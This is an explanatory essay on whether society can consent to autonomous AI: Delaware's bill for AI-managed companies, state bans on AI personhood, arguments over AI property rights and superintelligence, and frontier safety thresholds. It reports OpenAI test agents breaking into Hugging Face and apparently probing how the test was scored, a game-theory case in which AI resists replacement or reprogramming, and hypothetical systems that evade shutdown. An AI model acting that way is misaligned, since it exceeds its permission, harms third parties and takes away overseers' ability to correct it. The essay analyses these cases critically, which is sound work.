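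Delaware's proposal is more open. Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, announced it in July 2026. It would create an "artificial intelligence company", which an AI agent would manage and which would not need directors or staff. According to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, the company could pursue any lawful purpose except banking. Its single member, either a person or another organisation, would be liable for its debts only if the member left it short of capital or used it for fraud or to break the law.

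*AI In The Boardroom E5*, a review by the law firm Fasken dated 30 November 2026, reports that the bill awaits the legislature's return in January 2027. Under the bill, companies could operate only inside a 30-month trial, called a regulatory sandbox, and the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft from June, would authorise companies run by AI for a limited time and require applicants to be able to shut the agent down. If it passes, elected representatives will have given their approval after a public debate, which is a form of societal consent and much better than a loophole.

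The draft gives weaker protection to people who do no business with the company. An applicant must describe the risks to them and to the public, but when officials judge whether the applicant's plan is good enough, the draft requires them to ensure protection only for a "counterparty". It defines a counterparty as an entity that does business with the company, and it excludes individuals from the definition of "entity". Read literally, these definitions leave out ordinary customers as well as bystanders, though criminal and consumer protection laws would still apply to the applicant.

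A committee would decide which companies to admit. Its ten voting members would include the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice, while its four legislators would have no vote. Members would have to keep applicants' records confidential, and the state's Administrative Procedures Act, which normally lets people challenge officials' decisions in court, would not apply. Norm Ai, which puts law and regulation into AI systems, could plausibly gain from the scheme. The Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying the company.

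Delaware's choice would affect many more people than its roughly one million residents. Fasken notes that 68 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, had their legal home there in 2022. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts apply the law of a company's home state to its internal management. Bayern infers that if one jurisdiction permits companies run by software, they can probably operate in others. Other states could still regulate what such a company did on their territory, but they would have no say in whether it needed a human manager.

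### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part, and no user or developer could have authorised the break-in. According to a brief investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

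The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August, according to Fortune. In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the whole industry. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

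To judge whether the agents had divergent values, it helps to ask separately whether an agent stayed within its permission and whether the people affected share its priorities. An agent with a £500 limit that spends £600 on insulin for its stranded, diabetic user has exceeded its permission for a reason nearly everyone would endorse. An agent managing rented flats that evicts every family on the first day the law allows has stayed within its permission, but the families and many other people would reject its priorities.

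The agents in July failed on both counts. METR found that they seemed to be trying more to understand how the test's scoring worked than to steal the answers. Few people would consider that more important than another company's security. But society hardly needs a new procedure to decide whether agents may break into Hugging Face, because unauthorised access to computers is already a crime. The remedy for agents that exceed their permission is better control and prompt warning to anyone they harm.

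Better control would not help the evicted families, because the agent is already doing what its principal allows. Societal consent matters more in cases like theirs. The intrusion is still indirectly relevant to them, because a legislature might agree to let agents manage housing on condition that they never access tenants' private data, and this condition would do little if the agents could bypass it.

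### Whether AI systems should own property

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law should let some AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. They mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that are at least as smart as humans and can carry out complex plans over long periods. Salib and Goldstein's aim is to prevent a war, and their argument does not depend on whether these systems are conscious.

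Under current law an AI system is its developer's property. If its goals overlap only partly with the developer's, the developer will want to reprogram or replace it. The system will foresee this and have reason to resist, since either would stop it from achieving its goals. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever one side does, the other does better by attacking, yet both would be better off at peace than if both attacked. The numbers below are illustrative and not theirs, with the humans' payoff first in each cell.

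| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI doesn't attack, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If it does attack, they get 1 by attacking too and 0 by not attacking. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

A treaty would not help, because after a successful attack nobody would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough, since humans could not credibly promise to honour it as AI systems grew more capable. They propose ordinary trade, in which humans might offer computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment. Each deal would leave both sides better off and with more to lose from a war. If years of trade add 4 to each side's payoff from mutual peace, that payoff rises from 3 to 7, so attacking a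 peaceful partner for a payoff of 5 no longer makes sense.

With these payoffs, trade removes the incentive to attack a peaceful partner, but a side that expects to be attacked still does best by attacking. The argument also requires trade to remain more profitable than conquest. If an AI system became powerful enough to get 8 by attacking, attacking would again be its best choice whatever humans did. Owning property could make a system more or less likely to attack, since it would have more to lose from a war but also more resources to fight with. Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect this to last longer than many people think, because even a party that is worse at everything can profitably do the work at which its disadvantage is smallest.

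Hoel and Aguirre take nearly the opposite view. They think almost any rights for AI, including companies run only by machines, would gradually lead to human disempowerment. They want AI systems to be registered and controlled by humans, and to make decisions that people can read in court. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) is less certain of either position. It accepts that legal rights might help a rogue agent accumulate wealth, though a sufficiently powerful agent might do so without them. It also warns that a company could copy its agents to create huge numbers of legal persons.

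The dispute is partly about timing. According to AI Frontiers, today's language models probably should not have legal personhood, and Salib and Goldstein's argument concerns more capable systems. A legislature could refuse to let AI systems own property now and reconsider later without contradicting itself.

According to AI Frontiers, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to exclude AI from legal personhood since 2022, and four of those states had enacted them by September 2026.

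| State | Measure | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah | Ban AI legal personhood | Enacted in 2022, 2023 and 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from the legal meaning of "person" | Enacted in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would bar AI personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March 2026 |
| Missouri | Would bar AI from owning property or managing a company | Not enacted by September 2026 |
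| Ohio | Would declare AI nonsentient and bar personhood | Pending in June 2026 |
| Kentucky | Would confirm that AI is not a person | Announced in September 2026 |

The Tennessee measure is Public Chapter 781, and only two House members voted against it (FastDemocracy, 2025). The Ohio entry refers to the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, and the details of the Missouri bill come from KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that the Kentucky proposal would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

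By passing a law of this kind, elected representatives refuse, on behalf of everyone in the state, to let any AI system hold rights there, whatever its developer or user would like. A law granting those rights would give society's consent in the same way. Neither decision could be a product choice, because legal ownership imposes duties on strangers. If an agent owns a field, everyone else must stay off it.

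It is less clear how carefully the public considered the matter. Idaho's law came before ChatGPT and also covered animals, inanimate objects and the environment. AI Frontiers describes AI as almost an afterthought in the early bills. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that a legislator in Washington responded to a local vote on the rights of a river with a bill that excluded AI alongside weather and astronomical objects. The Oklahoma bill's sponsor had thought about AI, but mainly about liability. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) quotes him saying that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", and that companies must not shift the blame for accidents onto it.

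These laws are ordinary statutes that a legislature can repeal whenever it likes, so The Regulatory Review overstates the problem when it says they close the question permanently because they have no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing the science. A date for reconsideration would still be useful, because legislatures seldom return to old laws without a reason. Refusing ownership is probably easier to reverse than granting it, because repealing a ban takes a vote, while withdrawing ownership means taking property from owners who may by then be rich and have good lawyers.

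The enacted bans also leave a large gap because, as AI Frontiers notes, they do not address whether something that isn't a person can run a company. Under Idaho's ban, an AI system cannot own a warehouse, but a Delaware company managed by an AI system could perhaps buy one in the state. Missouri's bill would do more to close this gap, since it would stop AI systems from serving as managers or directors.

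### Are liability and insurance enough?

People can open a restaurant without asking the town to vote on it, even though the smell may annoy the neighbours and bad fish may poison customers. Anyone harmed can sue, and the restaurant's insurer pays. Most new businesses affect strangers in similar ways, so why should a business run by an agent be treated differently?

For an agent spending under a limit, this reply seems right. The user is easy to find, the sums are small, and courts already know how to deal with careless buyers. Some states have also ruled out one defence. Since 1 January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). A victim may still have to prove that a person or company was at fault, which is likely to be difficult when an advanced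 agent acts independently, according to AI Frontiers. Strict liability would avoid this problem because the victim would not need to prove fault.

Supporters of Delaware's plan claim that it would make liability work better. In the announcement quoted in PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, they argue that a legal identity creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". But this helps injured people only if the entity has money to pay them. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, worries about "outsourcing liability", WHYY reports. Spotlight Delaware also reports the usual reply, that every LLC protects its owners from automatic liability for its debts.

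Limited assets weaken the incentive to be careful. Steven Shavell, an economist, called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose an agent's company could cause $100 million of harm, and a $1 million precaution would cut the chance of it from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The precaution prevents $4 million of expected harm, so it is well worth buying. But if the company has only $10 million, the most it can lose is $10 million, and the precaution saves it just $400,000. In general, a company that cares only about its own losses will pay for a precaution if

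reduction in the chance of harm × the smaller of (harm, assets) > cost of the precaution.

The company would need to hold more than $25 million for this precaution to be worth its cost. Even then, if the harm occurred, the victims could be left with as much as $75 million in uncompensated losses. Delaware's requirement of adequate capital could solve much of this problem, depending on the amount required. Compulsory insurance could too, if insurers can estimate the risk, which is hard when companies of this kind have no claims history.

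An ordinary company with too little money is still somewhat careful because its managers fear prison, lawsuits and angry shareholders. A company with an AI manager has fewer people with those fears. AI Frontiers suggests that an agent with its own goals might respond to the threat of losing its assets or its access to computing power. This is one of the better arguments for letting it have assets, though nobody yet knows whether the threat would work.

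Liability has a more basic limit because it applies only to legal wrongs. If an agent buys a third of the houses in a small town and keeps them empty because empty houses need fewer repairs, it has committed no legal wrong, so an insurer would have no claim to pay. The residents' complaint is about the agent's priorities and the resources that let it act on them.

A human investor could also leave the houses empty without a vote, but the town's elected representatives could respond by taxing empty homes or restricting purchases. Similarly, the restaurant can open without a vote because legislatures have already passed laws on food hygiene, planning and employment. Society also chose to grant limited liability. The British Parliament made it generally available in 1855, after years of argument about whether investors should be personally liable for a company's debts.

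The comparison with ordinary business is a good argument against voting on each agent, but it doesn't show that society's consent is unnecessary, because society has already approved the rules that ordinary businesses operate under. Those rules probably cover an agent with a spending limit, and they cover much of what an agent does with a client's fund, as long as an accountable person can dismiss it. They cover a company with no human manager much less well. If a Delaware company of this kind harmed an Idaho resident, the resident could sue it but would normally recover no more than its insurance and whatever capital Delaware officials had thought adequate.

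## Can a society consent to a system it can no longer oversee or correct?

To sue a company run by an AI system, or to repeal the law that allowed it, and have either work as a remedy, people must be able to tell when the system is behaving badly and then make it stop. Some researchers expect that people will be unable to do one or both with some future AI systems.

Suppose a system designs medicines by methods no chemist can follow. The medicines seem to work, but some side effects might take twenty years to appear. People can no longer reliably judge the system's work, though they can still switch it off. A computer worm presents the opposite problem. Any good programmer can read its code and see what it does, but nobody can recall the copies.

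| | People can stop or change it | People cannot stop or change it |
|---|---|---|
| People can judge its work | A shopping assistant | A computer worm |
| People cannot judge its work | The medicine designer | A system that runs an economy by methods nobody understands and evades shutdown |

Consent to the medicine designer is at least possible, because a parliament could license it for five years and then decline to renew the licence. But the power to stop a system is much less useful to people who don't know when to use it. People can also lose that power even if the system never resists them. If a country's hospitals and power stations came to depend on one system, and the staff who used to do the work had retired, parliament could still legally switch it off but might never dare to.

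Experts do not generally think that current systems are beyond human control. *Managing AI Risks* (2023), a consensus paper by Stuart Russell, Daniel Kahneman, Jan Brauner, Sören Mindermann and others, listed an irreversible loss of control among the risks of upcoming systems. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged in February that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause such a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes it harder to judge them by test results.

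Events since then suggest that people are losing the ability to judge what AI systems do sooner than the ability to stop them. OpenAI took more than a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. But it could still contain them, and Axios reported in August that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, expects this to change soon. In September he said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that AI systems could start repeatedly improving themselves around 2027, though he did not know how long the process would take.

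### The argument that consent is impossible

Yampolskiy thinks nobody could validly consent to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. He argued on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in 2025 that people have to understand what they are consenting to, and that they cannot understand a system nobody can explain or predict. He concluded that the companies building superintelligence are experimenting on people, and that this experiment can never be ethical.

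A fuller version of the argument has four premises:

1. Consent is valid only if it is informed, voluntary and revocable.
2. Nobody can foresee what such a system would do, so consent to it would not be informed.
3. People who refused would have to live with the system anyway, so their acceptance would not be voluntary.
4. Nobody could undo the decision, so the consent would not be revocable.

If Yampolskiy is right to call it an experiment, a strict standard applies. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2023), American rules for federally regulated research give people the right to an informed decision about taking part, and participants cannot waive their protection. The rules are stricter than those for medical treatment because researchers seek information, whereas doctors are supposed to act in the patient's best interests. *Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI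 In Public* (Millar and Hepner, 2023) calls for similar principles to apply to robots on public streets, where people may not know they are taking part in a test.

### Could anyone know what they were agreeing to?

Yampolskiy defends the second premise by comparing a system that books flights with one that does new physics. Developers can test the booking system for foreseeable mistakes, such as choosing a flight that leaves after the date the traveller needs to arrive. They cannot write a test for the dangers of an invention that nobody has thought of yet, which the physics system might produce.

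This shows that people could not predict the system's individual actions, but they might still be able to predict the result. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster cannot predict the next move but can be quite sure of losing. People can give informed consent without foreseeing every step, as they do when they hire an architect. But the beginner can predict the result only because everyone knows that the grandmaster wants to win. To predict what a superintelligent system would bring about, people would need similar knowledge of its values, and a large part of the dispute is about whether they could get it.

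Conitzer raises a further difficulty that would remain even if the system meant to follow instructions. He thinks the system would probably have options that humans could not have imagined and that fit our concepts badly. In 1800, a village could have told a visiting engineer not to dam the river, but it could not have told him not to damage the ozone layer, because nobody knew it existed. Similarly, people consenting to superintelligence might set conditions and still leave out the ones that mattered most.

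The premise also rests on Yampolskiy's claim that control is impossible. He compares controlling AI to building a perpetual motion machine, because a "perpetual safety machine" would have to never make a serious mistake, however capable the system became and whoever attacked it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he contrasted this with ordinary computer security, where the victim of a hack can recover by getting a new password and credit card.

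The comparison with perpetual motion is too strong, because well-tested laws of physics rule out perpetual motion and no comparable law rules out a controllable AI system. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) states in its abstract that nobody has formally established that control is possible, and it offers arguments and evidence that full control is not. This is a good reason to make developers prove that they can control their systems, though it doesn't show that they will fail.

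The total risk also depends on how the yearly risk changes over time. A constant 1 per cent chance of disaster each year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century. If the chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total never reaches 2 per cent. The total risk can therefore stay low forever if safety improves quickly enough. Yampolskiy and his opponents disagree about whether it would for a system that keeps getting more capable.

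People could perhaps give informed consent to a known risk, as they do when they have a general anaesthetic. But nobody knows the risk here, and estimates run from very small to Yampolskiy's 99 per cent or more. Even consent to a known risk would need careful wording. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2 per cent chance of human extinction for the benefits of advanced AI. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. After 35 releases at 2 per cent each, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive, and someone who agreed only to the first release would not have consented to that cumulative risk.

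### The people who refuse

The third premise seems to forbid far too much, since nobody can opt out of a new airport's noise or a change in interest rates either. Häggström notes that giving everyone affected by a large engineering project the right to refuse it would amount to a ban on such projects and halt technological progress. Anything weaker leaves some people without a right to opt out, and he cites Hansson's view that the result should not be called informed consent. He concludes that the medical idea of informed consent does not fit decisions of this size. He asks instead for democratic consent, given in elections where the risks of AI are a central issue and voters know a good deal about them.

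That repair is sensible, but it depends on a condition that superintelligence might not meet. People who lose a vote usually have reason to accept the result because they can campaign against it and win next time, and because they keep rights that the majority may not vote away. If the winners install a system that no later majority can remove, the losers have also lost every future vote on the subject, so their complaint is much stronger than that of people who voted against the airport.

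Yampolskiy once proposed avoiding the need for agreement by giving each person a virtual universe run according to their own values. If this worked, people could exit a society whose values they rejected, but those who objected to the system running the computers could not leave it, because it would control every universe.

### Can people bind themselves for good?

Surgery is the most familiar counterexample to the argument as a whole. A patient agrees to an operation without knowing how it will go, and may not survive it. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to risk a bypass operation. Bostrom prefers this to the Russian roulette comparison in Yampolskiy and Tam Hunt's Nautilus article, *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), because refusing to play Russian roulette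 is safe, while refusing treatment for a fatal disease is not.

Surgery shows that consent can be valid under great uncertainty, but it is a poor model for consent to an AI system that would put everyone at risk at once and leave no one able to supervise it. A surgical patient accepts the risk only for herself. Other surgeons have usually performed the operation before, colleagues can step in if the surgeon starts behaving strangely, and the surgeon's power over her ends when she wakes up.

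Constitutions are a better comparison, because they bind whole societies for a long time, including people who voted against them. Germany's constitution even forbids amendments to some of its principles, including human dignity and democracy. But it also lets Germans replace it with a new constitution that they freely adopt. People write, interpret and enforce constitutions, so a constitution loses its force if enough people stop cooperating.

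Yampolskiy argues that nobody has ever created a perfectly safe human, but humans are close enough in intelligence and power that a group can control a ruler who turns dangerous. A system far more capable than everyone together would remove that protection.

The closest comparison may be selling oneself into slavery. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that such a contract should be void, because people cannot use their freedom to give up freedom altogether. Nozick disagreed, and thought that a free society would allow it. But even on his view, people could sell only themselves. A majority that hands a system permanent power over everyone also gives away the freedom of those who did not agree.

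The argument therefore does not prove that consent to such a system is impossible. A fully informed adult might be able to accept it on their own behalf, and a society could consent to a system whose work it cannot judge if people can still stop the system. But a majority probably lacks the authority to permanently give up everyone's ability to correct it.

### Prohibition until the public agrees

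On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Meghan, and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for the ban to stay in place until two conditions are met: most scientists agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in".

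Requiring both conditions is wise, because scientists can estimate a risk but have no special authority to accept it for everyone else, and a public that accepted it against their advice would not be well informed. The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, criticises companies for proceeding without "broad public consent". But "buy-in" is vaguer than consent. A good advertising campaign might produce it, as might assistants that gradually made their users more favourable to AI. The statement also leaves open whether the public could reverse its decision after the ban ended.

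Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. He thinks controlling it is impossible, so he expects that scientists could never honestly agree that it was safe. On his view, the statement's first condition would therefore result in a permanent ban too. He would still allow narrow systems, such as one that only predicts how proteins fold.

A ban would need at least the United States and China to cooperate. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher says he thinks this is more plausible than people assume, because the dangers will be easier to see as systems approach the threshold. Bostrom says a ban could go badly if governments exempted their armed forces, continued the work in secret or enforced the ban with oppressive surveillance. People would have good reason to want a say in that surveillance too.

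### Polls and signatures

The Future of Life Institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults around the start of October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that 64 per cent agreed with the statement's position and 5 per cent supported the status quo. The 64 per cent combined people who thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable with people who thought nobody should ever develop it. Both groups oppose developing it now, but they would disagree if someone offered a convincing proof of safety. The institute was also campaigning for one of the answers, which is a reason for some caution about the survey's wording.

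Even a carefully worded poll does not amount to consent. The respondents were all American, they knew that their answers would decide nothing, they had no chance to question experts or hear one another's reasons, and nobody had authorised them to answer for people who were not asked. Even if the figures had been reversed, developers could not have claimed that 64 per cent of Americans had given them permission.

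The poll is more useful as evidence against a claim that the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots have tacitly consented to where the technology is going. People can enjoy a product without endorsing its successors. Nate Hagens, the host of The Great Simplification, says that he likes using AI within limits and also wishes nobody had invented it. If most people feel even roughly as the poll suggests, their use of chatbots is very little evidence that they consent to superintelligence.

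Signatures are weaker evidence than a poll because signers are self-selected. An archived copy of the statement's website shows 71,390 signatures, or about one for every 115,000 people worldwide. That total includes 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

### Extending trust step by step

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say in *Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as people gain more trust in the systems' values and behaviour. They consider granting AI irrevocable, high-stakes power a much larger step that calls for extreme caution, and they want to avoid such decisions for now wherever possible.

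This policy fits the difference between consenting to surgery and consenting to slavery fairly well. People learn something each time they give a system more freedom, and they can take the freedom back if the system misuses it. The passage requires only that people keep the power to correct such a system until they know more, so it doesn't rely on Yampolskiy's assumption that nobody can ever control one.

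It is much less clear who would decide that the time had come. The constitution is Anthropic's document, and Lawfare finds it unclear for now what it means for the average person around the world. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that the US Constitution is strong partly because it is hard to amend, but thinks it is far too early to make Claude's equally hard to change. He is probably right, because a document with mistakes in it should be easy to correct. But if Anthropic can easily change the constitution, the passage on irrevocable power holds only as long as the company intends to keep it.

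Small steps could also add up to an irrevocable one without anyone deciding to take it. Suppose a ministry hands a tenth of its work to an AI system every year, and the officials who did that work leave. Each year's change is modest, and the ministry could still hire them back. After ten years, nobody remembers how to do the job, yet no single year's change would obviously have led a careful company or parliament to ask for consent. Askell and colleagues recognise that people might grant irrevocable power by accident, but to avoid this, someone would have to keep checking that the old arrangements still work and pay for officials who seem unnecessary.

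### The people who die waiting

Bostrom's main argument is that delay also has victims. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure, and these people have not consented to wait.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the yearly chance of dying would be about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

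(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97 per cent risk, and he says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In his later models, which allow for safety research, impatience and dislike of risk, the best course is often to move quickly until the technology exists, then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely.

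In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks most people would be appalled if someone offered them a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse, and he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. An argument about what would benefit people does not have to settle who may decide, so the omission is not a flaw in Bostrom's calculation. But the calculation alone does not give anyone permission to act on it, just as a doctor needs a patient's consent even for an operation that would help.

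Asking people would also reveal disagreements that an average hides. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from speed. Suppose a successful launch would add 20 years to everyone's life. By his formula, someone with 5 years left should accept a risk of up to 80 per cent (1 − 5/25), while someone with 60 years left should accept at most 25 per cent (1 − 60/80). At a risk of 50 per cent, the first person would rationally want the launch and the second would not, but a launch would expose both of them to the risk.

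Drug regulators make patients wait for trials, and some die waiting. In 2018 the United States passed a "right to try" law that lets people with life-threatening illnesses request certain drugs before approval. The law is easier to justify because the person who takes the drug bears most of the risk. A dying patient has a much weaker claim to try superintelligence, because everyone else would have to bear the risk too.

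Even so, supporters of a ban should take into account the deaths that would occur during a delay. The number of deaths a ban would cause depends partly on what narrower systems could do. If Yampolskiy is right that they could cure many diseases, a ban on superintelligence would lead to far fewer deaths, and Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments from another source could justify a much longer wait. A delay also leaves society able to reconsider. Parliament can lift a ban next year if too many people seem to be dying, though that will not help those who have already died.

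### People nobody can ask

More than two billion people alive today are children. Parents consent to medical treatment for their children, but they are supposed to act in the child's interests and hand over the decision when the child grows up. Parents can't normally agree to a decision that would leave no choices to hand over.

Future people cannot be asked for their consent. Bostrom openly leaves them out to study the interests of people alive now, and Häggström criticises him for this. Including them could change the answer a great deal. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom showed that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction, because so many people might live later.

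Future people can't consent to the debts, borders and nuclear waste they inherit, so requiring their consent could make every lasting decision illegitimate. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested that constitutions should expire after 19 years so that each generation could choose its own. Nobody adopted his plan, and later Americans have mostly managed without it because they could amend or repeal what they inherited. This suggests that people alive now may make lasting decisions without their descendants' consent, but should leave those descendants able to correct the mistakes. A permanent loss of control would violate this requirement even if every adult alive had voted for it.

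Many living adults also have no say. Yampolskiy observes that only the United States and China can currently build the most advanced systems. About four fifths of the world's population live elsewhere, and Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out. An American election about superintelligence would be much better than none, but American voters could not consent on behalf of someone in Nigeria. A wider decision would be difficult to organise, but that is not a reason to assume that the people left out agree.

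### A benevolent ruler nobody chose

Suppose scientists settle the main worry by proving that an AI system has good values and will keep them. It would end wars, cure cancer and treat everyone fairly, but nobody could ever remove it from power. Would it still need anyone's consent?

Society's consent may seem unnecessary if the system is neither selfish nor mistaken, since much of the reason for overseeing rulers is that they may be one or the other. A parent whose child would live under the system and die without it might reasonably think that insisting on a vote is pedantic.

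A queen who seized the throne, though, might govern perfectly. Her subjects would be healthy and rich, and she would never interfere with them unfairly. But they would have all this only because she wished it, and they could not make their own mistakes even if they wanted to. Her skill would not entitle her to rule, just as yours did not entitle you to run your friend's finances in Stone and Mittelstadt's example.

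The proof would also be harder to get than the example suggests. "Good values" has to mean good by some standard, and people disagree about meat, religion and how much freedom to give up for safety. A ruler who acted perfectly on what most educated Europeans thought right in 1800 would have kept women from voting. If the system could revise its values as people learned more, somebody would have to judge whether each revision was an improvement, and nobody could overrule the system. If it could not revise them, humanity would be stuck with the moral views people held at the time of the proof.

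A defender might answer that a truly good system would anticipate all this and leave people free to govern themselves. That seems right, but it would presumably also let people dismiss it, so it would no longer be a ruler nobody could remove. Askell and colleagues ask something like this of Claude, which is not supposed to undermine human oversight even when it is confident in its judgement. They accept that this might sometimes prevent it from doing good, because people cannot yet verify an AI system's values well enough to risk the alternative.

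Proven good values would still remove most of the danger, and they might justify the system acting without permission in an emergency. If it stopped a pandemic before parliaments could meet, few people would complain that it had not asked first. But the public would be entitled to have its power back once the pandemic was over.

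## Do the thresholds in frontier safety frameworks track these levels?

Several AI developers decide a few times a year whether a new model is too dangerous to release. They usually do so under a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the policy calls for more safeguards or a halt. These thresholds are the closest the industry has to an agreed line between ordinary and exceptional AI systems, so one might hope that they also mark the point where society's consent becomes necessary.

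### From a test to a decision

A framework consists mostly of if-then rules. The developer describes a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for signs of it. If the developer judges that a model has the ability, it has to add safeguards, restrict who can use the model, or stop.

Tests alone rarely settle whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. New models first go through tests that OpenAI can run on a large scale. Some of these tests can rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but none can prove that it has. OpenAI then looks at other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model, and makes a "holistic judgment". It has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold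 only because it could not rule this out.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts write a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the dangers that rival models pose anyway, the board and the trust must approve it too.

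### Ability and risk

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than 50 people. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "risk tolerance" for the maximum risk a company will accept, expressed as the probability and size of a harm.

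Suppose a model can help a chemistry graduate make a known poison, and 200 people a year would try to use it for an attack. If safeguards stop 99 per cent of them, and 5 per cent of the rest succeed, the expected number of attacks per year is

200 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.1,

or one every ten years. Safeguards that stop 99.9 per cent would reduce this to one a century. The model has the same abilities in both cases, so it crosses the same capability threshold. Someone still has to decide whether one attack a century is acceptable in return for whatever else the model does, and no test of the model can answer that. It is a choice of the same kind as the cut-off in a court's risk score.

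A developer's choice of safeguards implies a tolerance even if the developer never states one. Stelling and colleagues point out that an implied tolerance is hard for outsiders to examine, and that stating it makes it obvious when a company lowers its standards.

### The thresholds developers use

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four times by July. The July version has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A system meets the first if it can help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the second if it can replace the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop new ones. Another threshold covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, meaning systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access, autonomy and capacity for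 deception to carry out catastrophic sabotage.

The remaining threshold is for automated research. Anthropic will consider it met if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress. In the policy's example, a normal year of progress is equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power, 3-fold from more computing and 3-fold from better methods. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). The doubling must also plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from more staff or chips.

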